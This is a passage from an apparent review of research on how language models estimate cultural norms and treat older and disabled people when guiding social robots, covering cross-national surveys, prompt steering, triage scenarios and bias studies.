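If the Western-norm view is right, the models should describe rich Western societies best, and at first sight they did. After removing each society's overall difference in level, the researchers measured the remaining error across its 150 scenarios. Among the 85 societies with a score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, error fell as development rose, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77.

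Most of this relation disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much a society's norms differed from other societies' and how widely its average survey ratings ranged from the least acceptable scenario to the most acceptable. The standardised effect of development was then −0.14 for GPT-5 and −0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both still statistically significant. For the other two models it was indistinguishable from zero.

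The second feature matters because the models' ratings span so much of the scale. Suppose a model rates one behaviour at −2 and another at 2 for every society. In a society whose averages are −1.8 and 1.8, it is off by 0.2 points each time. In a society whose averages are −1 and 1, it is off by a full point each time, although it ranks the two behaviours correctly in both societies. Average ratings tended to be further apart in more developed societies, so the models would have looked more accurate there even without having more information about those societies. Careless answers could add to the effect, since random ratings pull averages towards the middle, and the share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies. Development and the spread of the ratings are so closely correlated (r = 0.71) that a statistical adjustment can't fully separate them.

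The models' rankings of scenarios matched people's best in the West (which here includes all of Europe) and Latin America, and worst in Africa. But the models were best at estimating how societies departed from the worldwide average in Asia, where they recovered 26 to 44 per cent of the measured departures, compared with 18 to 29 per cent in the West. The models fit Western societies better mainly because their general estimate of normal behaviour is closer to those societies' norms. There is little sign that they better predict what makes each Western society distinctive.

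### What the models assume when no society is named

The researchers also had each model rate the same 150 scenarios with no society named in the prompt. They compared this default prediction with the same model's estimates for each of the 90 societies by taking the average difference per scenario.

The estimates for the United States were the closest to the default in GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus 4.6 they came second, at 0.17 points from the default, behind Australia at 0.16. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also near the top. The United States ranked only between 40th and 81st in how close the models' estimates for each society were to the average of the others, so being typical does not explain its closeness to the default.

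The case for American bias is less clear when each model's default is compared with what people in the 90 societies actually said. Americans' surveyed norms ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness to the default, depending on the model.

The claim that models predict American norms is well supported only in the sense that a model answers much the same way when a prompt names no group as when it names Americans. Those answers don't necessarily match what Americans think, because the model's estimates for Americans are themselves inaccurate. Across Western societies, the models' estimates missed the survey averages by 0.64 to 0.93 points on average, several times the difference between their default answers and their answers for the United States. Someone building a robot for homes in Ohio can't assume that a default prediction will suit the people there, even if designers elsewhere are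 right to complain that it leans American.

The second ranking does not rule out a lean, because fourth to 24th out of 90 is still nearer than most. The models' ratings were also lower on average than people's, which may have affected the order by bringing them closer to the ratings of stricter societies.

The lean was small, with the default 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of a model's estimates for all 90 societies, on a scale 5 points long. Any error from American bias is smaller than the error that remains when the prompt names the right country.

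### How well models estimate norms within the United States

These results seem to conflict with an earlier study by members of the same team. Strimling and colleagues compared models with 555 Americans, each of whom had rated 50 of the 555 possible combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 situations on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings had a typical error of 0.68 points and were closer than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer than at least 98 per cent of participants. The correlations between the models' estimates and the averages ranged from 0.91 to 0.95.

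The comparison favoured the models, since only they were asked to estimate an average. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that judging what is appropriate partly involves judging what others accept. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), removed the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked about a population's average.

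Both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. Most of the variation among the 555 scenarios is between behaviour that nearly everyone accepts and behaviour that nearly everyone condemns. A model can score very well on such a list by learning norms that Americans share with most of the world, and the study covered only one country, so it could not separate these shared norms from specifically American ones. In the 90-society study, the correlations within single societies are almost as high, even though the models capture very little of how societies differ.

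The models' success in the United States also did not fully extend to other societies. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison with individuals in all 90 societies. The version of GPT-5 that had beaten 99 per cent of the Americans beat 55 per cent of a society's respondents on average, with a range of 5 to 94 per cent across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 82 per cent. The studies used different scenarios and rating scales, and this comparison penalises estimates that are too high or too low overall, so not all of the drop reflects ignorance of other cultures.

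Even within the United States, the models made some of the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues found that three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, probably because participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four rated mumbling at the cinema as less appropriate than people did, although it disturbs others less than talking normally, and rated kissing there as more appropriate. The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates brought little improvement because the models shared errors. Averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because their errors differed, and combining estimates from people and models worked best. A robot designer who wants to check a model's estimates would therefore gain more from a few people's estimates than from another model's.

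### From people's behaviour to a robot's

Eriksson and colleagues give social robots as one reason for their study, but their participants rated only human behaviour. Inferring anything about robots from the results assumes that people who disagree about what a person may do will disagree in the same way about what a robot may do, and that a model will make the same errors about robots as it does about people.

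There are reasons to doubt the first assumption. Arabs and Germans differ in how far they stand from other people, but in an experiment by Eresha and colleagues, both groups placed two robots almost the same distance apart. Where a cultural difference shrinks or vanishes with robots, a compressed prediction could be right by accident. The difference could also be larger with robots if one society has strong views about machines that are unrelated to how people treat each other. The second assumption is just as open to doubt, because GPT-4 tended to rate a robot and a person alike when participants did not.

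The results by behaviour are also discouraging for predicting what people expect of robots. A household robot is unlikely to kiss or flirt with anyone. It is much more likely to interrupt a conversation, block a doorway or start vacuuming while someone is on the phone. People who object to those things would probably call them inconsiderate rather than vulgar. If the finding carries over to robots, cultural differences in what people expect from them are mostly the kind that the models predicted badly.

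Robots also need norms about objects and places, which a list of human behaviours hardly covers. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether models can use the norms of tasks such as cleaning and tidying to work out what a person is referring to. For instance, someone who asks a robot to bring a cup normally means a clean one. Even the strongest models had trouble applying such unstated norms consistently. Even perfect estimates of the averages in the 90-society survey therefore wouldn't show that a model can apply these norms.

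## Whether naming the culture makes a robot's choices fit it

Models did poorly at matching the norms of a culture named in the prompt in the 90-society survey of everyday norms. This counts against the steering view, which holds that a model already knows the norms of many cultures and that naming one in the prompt is enough to make the model use them. Models do much better with documented customs.

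### What a country's name adds

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built a test called CultureLens from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes social customs country by country. The test has 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do with it. According to the Atlas, Indonesians put the present aside and open it later.

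The researchers gave the scenarios to three open models of modest size: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B. Two other language models judged whether the advice agreed with the documented custom. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86 per cent of the time.

| What the prompt contained | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
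| The situation and the country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The situation, the country and the documented custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |

In every model, naming the country improved the advice for at least 74 of the 75 countries, and it helped most where the advice fitted worst without it. When no country was named, the advice fitted the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand 22 to 26 points better than it fitted the rest of the world. Naming the country reduced that gap to 7 to 9 points.

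Arif and colleagues also examined the numbers each model computes just before it starts to answer. Naming the United States changed these numbers less than naming any other country. The more a country's name changed them, the more the advice for that country tended to improve. Both findings fit the idea that the models have an American default, which a country's name can partly undo.

Other tests of cultural prompting gave similar results. Luther and Brown found that it reduced the total distance from their six countries for seven of eight models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains seen earlier in proprietary models also appear in open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The researchers then used software to search for better prompts and tested those prompts on countries left out of the search. The new prompts could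 improve the average fit, but the fit was still poor for some countries.

The effect of naming the culture also depends on how the model has to answer. When Arif and colleagues let the models choose between two options, they picked the documented one 76 to 87 per cent of the time with the country named, compared with 70 to 78 per cent without it. Even in the scenarios where a model chose correctly, its open-ended advice agreed with the custom only 65 to 81 per cent of the time. A robot that scores a fixed list of actions, as SayCan does, faces something like the easier task of choosing between options, while a robot that composes its own words or gestures faces the harder one.

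CultureLens compares models' answers with a website's content, not with people's answers. The models may have seen that website in training, and its writers presumably chose customs that a visitor would notice. This could explain why naming a country helps so much more in CultureLens than in the survey, which asked about talking and reading newspapers as well as kissing.

### Touches for Chinese and Belgian settings

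In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe ways to express 12 emotions by touching a bare forearm or hand. The prompt specified a Chinese setting, a Belgian one or neither. Half of the descriptions had a robot touching a person, and the rest had a person touching a robot. For anger, one Belgian version was a swift slap to the back of the hand, and one Chinese version was a quick, firm drag down the arm.

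Ren and Belpaeme showed the descriptions to 90 people. Half of the 36 Chinese participants and half of the 36 Belgians read descriptions of touches written for a Chinese setting, and the other halves read those written for a Belgian one. The remaining 18 people, whose cultural background was not specified, read descriptions from the prompts that named no culture. After each description, participants picked one of the 12 emotions or "none of these", so someone guessing would be right one time in 13, or 7.7 per cent.

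| Share who recognised the emotion | Anger | Fear | Love | Sympathy | Gratitude | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese readers, Chinese touches | 50.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 24.1% |
| Belgian readers, Belgian touches | 59.3% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 20.4% | 22.2% |
| Belgian readers, Chinese touches | 18.5% | 9.3% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Chinese readers, Belgian touches | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 13.0% |
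| Unspecified readers, no culture named | 48.1% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 20.4% |

Readers whose culture matched the prompt recognised these six emotions significantly more often than chance. They did not reliably recognise the other six, which included happiness, pride and envy. Belgians reading Chinese touches recognised only love. Chinese participants reading Belgian touches recognised two emotions, probably anger and fear. The paper's text lists anger and love, but its table marks anger and fear and puts love at 1.9 per cent. Average recognition of the first six emotions was about 36 per cent for matched readers and about 15 per cent for mismatched ones.

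This is good evidence that the models wrote different touches for the two countries and that the differences mattered to readers. It is weaker evidence that naming the culture helps a designer. Readers in the unspecified group recognised the same six emotions from touches written without a named culture. Ren and Belpaeme did not show those touches to the Chinese and Belgian participants, and a designer needs that comparison most. If those participants had understood them as well as the touches written for their own culture, naming the right culture would have gained nothing, while naming the wrong one would still have done harm.

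People can also recognise a touch without wanting it. Matched readers judged about 21 per cent of the touches inappropriate, and mismatched readers 29 to 32 per cent. According to the paper's abstract, readers found touches more appropriate when a human touched a robot than when a robot touched a human, but a passage in the results has the reverse. The counts across all five groups support the abstract. Readers judged 517 of 1,620 touches on humans inappropriate, compared with 271 of 1,620 touches on robots.

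Even when the culture matched, Chinese and Belgian readers each rejected 29 per cent of the touches that a robot would give a person. Participants described many of the gestures as too intimate or unnatural. Ren and Belpaeme had deliberately put few social restrictions in the prompts, so prompts with more restrictions might do better.

Each condition had 18 readers who made three judgements each, so every percentage in the table comes from 54 judgements. The significance tests treat these judgements as independent, which makes the results look somewhat firmer than they are. Everyone read the descriptions in English, and nobody was touched. A reader may like a sentence about fingertips running down an arm, but that is weak evidence of how the same touch would feel from a machine.

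### Whom a robot should help first

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tests decisions with more at stake. In one of its nine scenarios, a companion robot has time for a single ten-minute session before it shuts down for the night, and the model must choose whether the robot calms a ten-year-old autistic child or a grandparent with dementia. In another, set in a smoke-filled hotel, the model chooses between three wheelchair users and one. In a third, it chooses between a chief executive and a homeless man who both need physiotherapy.

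The researchers wrote the scenarios in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite with four kinds of prompt, and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions (9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 100).

They did not put the scenarios to people. Their benchmark is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The experiment estimates how strongly people in each country favour sparing more people over fewer, the young over the old, and people of higher status over people of lower status. A country's score shows where its preference falls between the weakest and the strongest of 117 countries:

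score = (country's preference − weakest preference) / (strongest preference − weakest preference)

| Moral Machine score | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Participants in all four countries leaned the same way on all three questions and differed only in how strongly, so a score of 0 does not mean indifference. Japanese participants had the weakest preference for sparing the larger group, but they still clearly favoured doing so.

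These scores and a model's choices are in different units, so Ng and Kasneci compared the order of the countries. They used a version of Kendall's tau, which compares countries two at a time. A pair is concordant if the model favours the young more often in the country with the higher score, discordant if it does so less often, and tied if it does so equally often in both.

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + tied)

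Suppose that a model helps the younger person this many times out of 100 (the second row is invented):

| | Mexico | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine score, sparing the young | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Times the model helps the younger person | 90 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

Four countries make six pairs. Mexico and the United States are tied, and each ranks above Japan and China in both rows, which gives four concordant pairs. Japan and China are discordant, because Japan has the higher score but the model favours the young more often in China. Tau is therefore (4 − 1) / 6, or 0.5. It would be 1 if all six pairs were in the right order and −1 if all were reversed.

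Across all 864 pairs in the study, tau was 0.086, which means that pairs in the right order outnumbered pairs in the wrong order by only about 74. Mistral Large had the highest tau, at 0.315, followed by Gemini at 0.069, GPT-4o at 0.009 and DeepSeek at −0.051.

The models differed most on age. Ng and Kasneci also examined each country's 100 answers to a scenario separately. They counted the answers as tracking the benchmark if more of that country's three pairs were concordant than discordant. On young versus old, Mistral's answers tracked it in 85.4 per cent of cases, DeepSeek's in 37.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's in 27.1 per cent each. Choosing Mistral would have done more to make a care home's robot reflect local views on age than anything the home wrote in the prompt.

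Some disagreements between models are worrying even without a benchmark. In the English scenarios about status, DeepSeek chose the higher-status person about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini about 90 per cent, so a patient's place in the queue could depend on which company supplied the model.

Answers in a single language could also reverse between settings. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, but leaned towards the older applicant in 13 of 16 when a robot at a service kiosk could process only one benefits claim. There may be good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but one scenario per setting is not enough to separate a view about age from a reaction to the particular story.

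### How a fixed answer can look like cultural sensitivity

In just over half of the 576 sets of 100 answers, the model gave the same answer every time. This was most common when the choice was between many people and few. A model that always helps the larger group has no sensitivity to culture, yet it can still score well, as another invented example shows:

| | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
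|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine score, sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Times the model helps the larger group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The three pairs that include Japan are concordant and the other three are tied, so tau is 0.5. The American answers count as tracking the benchmark, although the model always chose the larger group in English and varied its answers only in Japanese. If it had also chosen the larger group 100 times in Japanese, all six pairs would be tied and tau would be 0.

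Rigid answers of this kind account for much of the study's best-known comparison. Ng and Kasneci count a set of answers as well calibrated if it tracks the benchmark and the model chooses, at least half of the time, the option that all four populations favour.

| Share of answer sets | English (US) | Spanish (Mexico) | Chinese (China) | Japanese (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 30.5% | 31.9% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
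| Well calibrated, without near-fixed answers | 9.7% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Tracks the benchmark, whichever option the model favours | 38.9% | 40.3% | 36.8% | 44.4% |

The claim that models are nearly twice as well calibrated in the Western languages is based on the first row. The second row leaves out sets in which the model gave the same answer at least 95 times in 100. In that row, all the percentages are low, and Japanese is only slightly behind English.

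Japanese ranks first in the last row, which adds up the paper's three categories of tracking. In many Chinese and Japanese sets, the models reflected those countries' weaker preferences but went too far, favouring the smaller group, the older person or the person of lower status. The Western advantage in the first row depends on counting those answers as failures. Counting them that way is right only if Japanese people, who would spare the child in a car crash, would also send the robot to the child first.

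### From car crashes to care homes

Ng and Kasneci had no data on that. A preference about who should survive a crash may not carry over to a choice about who should wait. Someone might spare a child in a crash because the child has more years left to live, but that is no reason to give the child tonight's calming session.

The researchers acknowledge the problem but reply that both situations force a choice between two parties who would each suffer, and that people weigh number, age and status in both. Tau requires only that the countries keep the same order in the two settings, even if the strength of a preference changes. For example, if Mexicans favour the young more than the Chinese do in a crash, they must also do so in a care home. The researchers concede that they cannot verify that the order stays the same.

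The reply is a reasonable defence of tau, but it doesn't justify the calibrated shares, which also assume that each population would favour the same side in both settings. The order itself could change when robots are involved, just as the difference in spacing between Arabs and Germans almost disappeared when they placed two robots. The best solution would be to ask people in the four countries about the nine scenarios, which would cost far less than the Moral Machine did.

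The order of the options is another weakness. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, so a model that tended to pick the first option would seem to favor them. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting 5 or 10 points from every share. But subtracting the same amount everywhere can't reverse the ranking of two countries, so the check would miss a bias that was stronger in one language than in another.

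The tests date from April 2025, and none of the four models is current. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a robot built today would do, although anyone could repeat the tests on newer models.

### Country names, reasoning and examples

The four kinds of prompt are the most direct test of whether a prompt can steer a robot's decisions. The first gave the scenario in the local language without naming a country. The second told the model which country it was in and that its decisions should reflect local values. The third also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The fourth kept all of this and added examples of what people in the country tend to prefer.

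| Prompt | Tau | Sets with the same answer all 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario in the local language | 0.051 | 59% |
| With the country named | 0.051 | 67% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | −0.079 | 27% |
| With examples of local preferences as well | 0.319 | 57% |

Naming the country made no difference overall, but it lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.056 to −0.111. The first prompt had already used the local language, which didn't make the models much more sensitive to the country either. In the survey of everyday norms, local-language prompts had brought only modest gains. Reasoning made the models' answers vary more, but the new variation put the countries in the wrong order slightly more often than in the right one.

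Only the examples helped, and Ng and Kasneci wrote them to agree with the Moral Machine scores. In one, they wrote that people in the country often tend to prioritise the many, though in some cases they might put the few first. The researchers then scored the models against the preferences the prompt had just described.

Ng and Kasneci argue that the gains are too uneven for simple priming to explain them. With examples, tracking rose from 31 to 81 per cent on status and from 33 to 63 per cent on age, but it fell from 46 to 25 per cent on many versus few. GPT-4o's tau did not improve at all. The unevenness shows that the models were not merely copying the hints, but it doesn't show that they were using their own knowledge of the four countries. A designer who already knows what people in a country prefer can sometimes get a model to act on those preferences, but learning them means asking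 people, which the model's prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ng and Kasneci suspect that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. They cite a tau of 0.315 for Mistral with the plain prompt, but their table gives that as its score across all four kinds of prompt. The examples raised Mistral's tau by 0.241 over the plain prompt, so its lead with the plain prompt may be smaller than they suggest. Mistral's results on age still support their view, since no prompt closed a gap of that size on its own for every model.

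### When the prompt is wrong about the culture

Some of the facts a designer supplies about a culture will be wrong. They might come from a travel website, an old staff manual or a table of greetings like the one in Hussain and colleagues' robot. Arif and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding a false custom to the prompt, for example that Indonesians open presents as soon as they receive them.

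When the prompt named a country, agreement with the documented custom fell for all three models, to 17.6 per cent for Llama, 16.2 per cent for Gemma and 42.9 per cent for Qwen. When they had only to choose between two options, they were right 29 to 44 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Llama and Gemma could often give good advice from the country's name alone, and the false claim overrode that ability without erasing it. In one set of scenarios, the researchers picked out those where the models had given good advice from the name. When the researchers added the false claim, Llama kept to that advice in 25.5 per cent of them and Gemma in 17.6 per cent. When they then blocked the connections through which the words of the claim could influence the answer, the good advice came back in 88.9 per cent of cases for Llama and 85.7 per cent for Gemma.

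How far the models followed the claim depended heavily on its presentation.

| Share of advice that still matched the documented custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| False claim stated without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| False claim attributed to hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| False claim followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

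Qwen looked much more robust than the other two models until the claim came with a source. A designer who has a robot look up local customs is providing a source, and the robot would probably act on any error in it. Adding a sentence that tells the model the information may be wrong is an easy precaution, though it would presumably also weaken the effect of correct information.

Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept the false claim. Llama rejected it 28.4 per cent of the time without the country and 17.9 per cent with it, while Gemma's rate fell from 25.7 to 17.1 per cent. Arif and colleagues suggest that a strange custom becomes more believable when it is tied to a particular place. In a small sample of cases where Llama had picked the false option, it often made up a cultural reason for it. One such reason was that men in Spain don't shake hands with the left hand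 because people there consider it unclean.

The models sometimes ignored a true custom when the prompt didn't name the country. When told correctly that people stand close together, but not where, Llama still recommended keeping an arm's length away. For countries outside the English-speaking five, when a true custom differed from the models' defaults, they followed it 61 to 67 per cent of the time without the country's name and 88 to 92 per cent with it. Someone who tells a robot to come closer without mentioning where they are from may therefore still get the default distance.

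These results come from English prompts and from models with no more than 27 billion parameters. Larger ones may be harder to mislead.

Arif and colleagues also tried to fix this weakness through training. Training on good answers about each country improved the models' advice but made them even more likely to accept a false custom. Adding examples of answers that correct a false claim raised resistance to between 85 and 92 per cent, and worked equally well for eight countries left out of the training.

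The retrained models were also less willing to accept true customs and to do what a person in the scenario had asked for. This drawback matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. If a woman in Jakarta tells her robot that her family opens presents straight away, she is contradicting the Cultural Atlas, but she is right about her family. A model trained to defend the national custom might correct her. The original models would be more likely to believe her, just as they would believe a faulty guidebook. A robot has to treat a claim about Indonesia differently from a claim about her home to handle both correctly, but the only standard for a right answer in CultureLens is the country's custom.

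## Older adults and disabled people: what models assume and what people say

A robot's prompt can include a person's age or disability as well as their country. A care home might tell its robot that a resident is 84 or blind, or a robot with a camera might guess. Age and disability can affect what a person is able to do as well as what they like, which is mostly not true of nationality. Mistakes can therefore be more serious than a wrong greeting. If a robot rearranges a blind man's kitchen, for example, he may not be able to find his pills.

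### Two models and about eighty descriptions of people

Azeem and colleagues tested how labelling a person changes a model's choice between standing close to them, at a moderate distance or far away. Their prompts used about 80 descriptions of gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. The disability list covered wheelchair users, amputees, people with ADHD or Down syndrome, and blind, deaf, nonspeaking, paralysed and autistic people, with "able-bodied" and "nondisabled" for comparison. The age list ran from "child" to "older adult", "elderly" and "old". They also tried some words that many of the people they describe find insulting, such as "mute" and "Gypsy".

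The researchers scored the options by probability, as SayCan does. They ran each prompt only once because a single pass through the model gives these probabilities exactly. The models were text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. Both are now so old that the results are best treated as historical.

| The model's choice | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
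| The person would prefer the robot to stand far away | Autistic | Atheist, Jewish |
| The robot should have low trust in the person | Blind, paralysed, "mute", "Gypsy" | Nonspeaking, "mute", Black, Brown, African-American, and ten nationalities including Nigerian, Chinese and American |
| The robot's face should show sadness | Blind, paralysed, amputee, "mute", Palestinian | Paralysed, old, elderly |
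| The robot's face should show disgust | None | Iraqi, Christian, Muslim, Jewish |
| The robot's face should show fear | None | Arab |

Azeem and colleagues count "far" as a harmful answer because keeping away from people is a common way to slight them. But they didn't ask any autistic people where they would like a robot to stand. Some may want more room and would welcome GPT-3.5's prediction. The results show that the models treated people differently because of a label, but not whether the predictions about distance were wrong.

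The trust prompt was about a factory robot deciding how much to trust a human coworker. In the underlying research, the robot uses this trust to weigh the person's commands against its own. A robot that followed GPT-3.5 would therefore have given less weight to a blind coworker's commands. Mistral gave low trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone, so small differences determined which groups were assigned low trust. It also gave low trust a probability above 0.5 for "a man" and "an adult", which doesn't match any familiar prejudice, so some of its pattern may come from accidents of wording.

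The models' choices of facial expression can be compared with at least some testimony from disabled people. When Azeem and colleagues added neutral, confused and pitying faces to the options, GPT-3.5 chose pity for blind people, and Mistral chose it for disabled and paralysed people. The paper cites research in which disabled people describe such pity as harmful.

The models' answers also changed with the word used for a group, even though the word doesn't change people's habits or wishes. Mistral chose a sad face for "old" and "elderly" people but a happy or surprised one for "an older adult". GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for "a Gypsy person" but not for "a Romani person", although both terms refer to the same people. Adding a second label could also reverse the answer. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for a White man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD.

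### Who gives help and who receives it

In other prompts, the model had to choose between two people. A model may favour whoever comes first, so Azeem and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results:

p(A) = [p(A | A comes first) + p(A | B comes first)] / 2

The scores here are p(A) minus p(B), the difference between the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to two options, and range from −1 to 1. When the task was to choose someone to carry a heavy box, GPT-3.5 favored a nondisabled person over a disabled one by 0.98 on average, and by 0.67 when the task was to choose someone to cook dinner. The type of disability made almost no difference to these choices. When two hotel guests needed help with luggage, it favored helping the disabled guest by 0.97. In the luggage scenario, it also favored "an adult" over all other age groups, including the elderly, by an average of 1.00.

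Mistral had the opposite bias on chores. It was biased toward asking the disabled person, by 0.33 for the box and 0.35 for the cooking. A designer who replaced GPT-3.5 with Mistral would have gone from excluding disabled people from work to giving them more than their share.

Azeem and colleagues judge Mistral the less biased of the two because its harmful answers were spread more evenly over the descriptions. They calculated how likely each description was to have been in the prompt, given a harmful answer:

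share of a description = p(harmful answer | description) / (sum of the same probability over all descriptions)

Equal shares score 100 per cent. Mistral scored at least 61 per cent in every comparison, while GPT-3.5 scored 20 per cent or less in several. However, the measure makes Mistral look better than it should, because the shares don't depend on how common harmful answers are. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two descriptions give the same shares as 0.009 and 0.001, although harmful answers would almost never appear in the second case. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers a probability close to zero for most descriptions, while Mistral gave them a moderate probability for nearly all.

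### Personal labels in later models

Korpan (2025), in *Encoding Inequity*, extended this work to care robots. He had GPT-4o describe itself as a caregiving robot, including its appearance, manner and duties, for 138 kinds of people and once with no person named. He then used software to measure the wording and emotional tone of the descriptions. Those for disabled people were less positive, with an average tone of 0.125, compared with 0.153 for age groups and the same for ethnic groups and nationalities. Descriptions for age and disability labels also had shorter sentences, which Korpan thinks may reflect a more paternalistic idea of care.

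This is weak evidence of a stereotype. GPT-4o wrote only one description for each label, and a passage about helping someone with chronic pain will contain gloomier words than one about speaking Bengali. The age labels included infants and teenagers, so their average is a poor measure of how it describes older people.

Korpan found that the vocabulary of the description without a label was closest to that of the descriptions for older people and for people with cognitive or physical disabilities. A default prediction therefore doesn't always assume a young, able-bodied user. When the prompt mentioned care, GPT-4o wrote as if for someone old or disabled. A healthy woman of 70 might find a robot built on that assumption hard to bear.

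Newer models have also treated disabled people differently in traffic. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether models would have a car stop for various pedestrians. Every model stopped less often for a "paralysed" pedestrian. Llama-3.1 stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99.6 per cent for every other disability. Qwen-3's median across groups was about 70 per cent, but it stopped for paralysed pedestrians 10 per cent of the time. The models may have treated the scene as impossible because "paralysed" suggests someone who can't walk across a road. But many paralysed people cross roads in wheelchairs, and they need the car to stop at least as much as anyone else.

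A model can sound friendly while treating someone unfairly. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT judged two CVs that were identical except that one included disability-related content. ChatGPT often praised the CV with this content too warmly while playing down the candidate's experience. The paper also cites three studies in which models rated sentences as more negative or toxic because they contained words about disability.

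### Which jobs older adults would give a robot

Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, interviewed 385 people aged 65 to 99 in public places around Hong Kong. None had experience with robots. The researchers told them to imagine a robot that could do household tasks as well as a person. For each of 48 tasks, participants rated their preference for human or robot help from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot), with 3 meaning no preference.

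The older adults most wanted a robot to move heavy objects (3.80) and clean the windows (3.76). They preferred a person to entertain them (2.24) and to decide what medicine they should take (2.11), but they wanted the robot to remind them to take it (3.54). A model that had learned a single rule, either that older people want robots involved in their health or that they don't, would get one of the two medicine questions wrong. Lee and colleagues also review earlier studies, several with only 21 to 32 participants, in which older adults likewise welcomed robots for fetching things and giving information but not for personal care.

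The researchers then grouped participants by how many of six basic activities, such as bathing, dressing and eating, they could manage without help.

| Average preference (above 3 favours a robot) | Independent | Partially dependent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Walking | 2.98 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
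| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Calling family or friends | 2.31 | 2.44 | 2.77 |
| Being entertained | 2.21 | 2.22 | 2.31 |

People who could bathe alone wanted a human helper, while those who needed help leaned towards a robot. Dependence accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in answers, far more than personal characteristics explained in Hostettler's study of robot arms. The overall average was 2.64, so a model that predicted this average perfectly would have the robot leave bathing to a person, which is the wrong choice on average for both groups that need help.

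Needing help didn't make people prefer robots in general. All three groups wanted a person to help them eat and keep them entertained. Answers also varied within groups. For bathing, the standard deviation among dependent people was 0.82, so some of them will still have wanted a human.

*Robotic Services Acceptance in Smart Environments With Older Adults* suggests one reason for the change. Its participants had all tried a robot's services, and all said they would live with a robot if they could no longer do their daily tasks. Many preferred a robot's help to burdening their children. The human in Lee and colleagues' question could be a daughter, a nurse or a stranger, and people who live alone may picture a different person than those who live with family do.

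The figures from Hong Kong have other weaknesses. The dependent participants needed help with at least four of the six activities, yet the researchers met them in public, so the sample probably missed many housebound people. The researchers also excluded people diagnosed with cognitive impairment. Everyone answered only once, so the study can't show that people change their minds as they come to need more help.

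Even so, a person's abilities seem to be a better guide to their preferences than their age. Hostettler reviews two experiments in which participants' age did not affect which direction they wanted a robot to approach from or how close they let it come. If that is typical, adding "an older adult" to a prompt about distance gives a model little useful information, though it may still change the answer.

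### Acting without being asked

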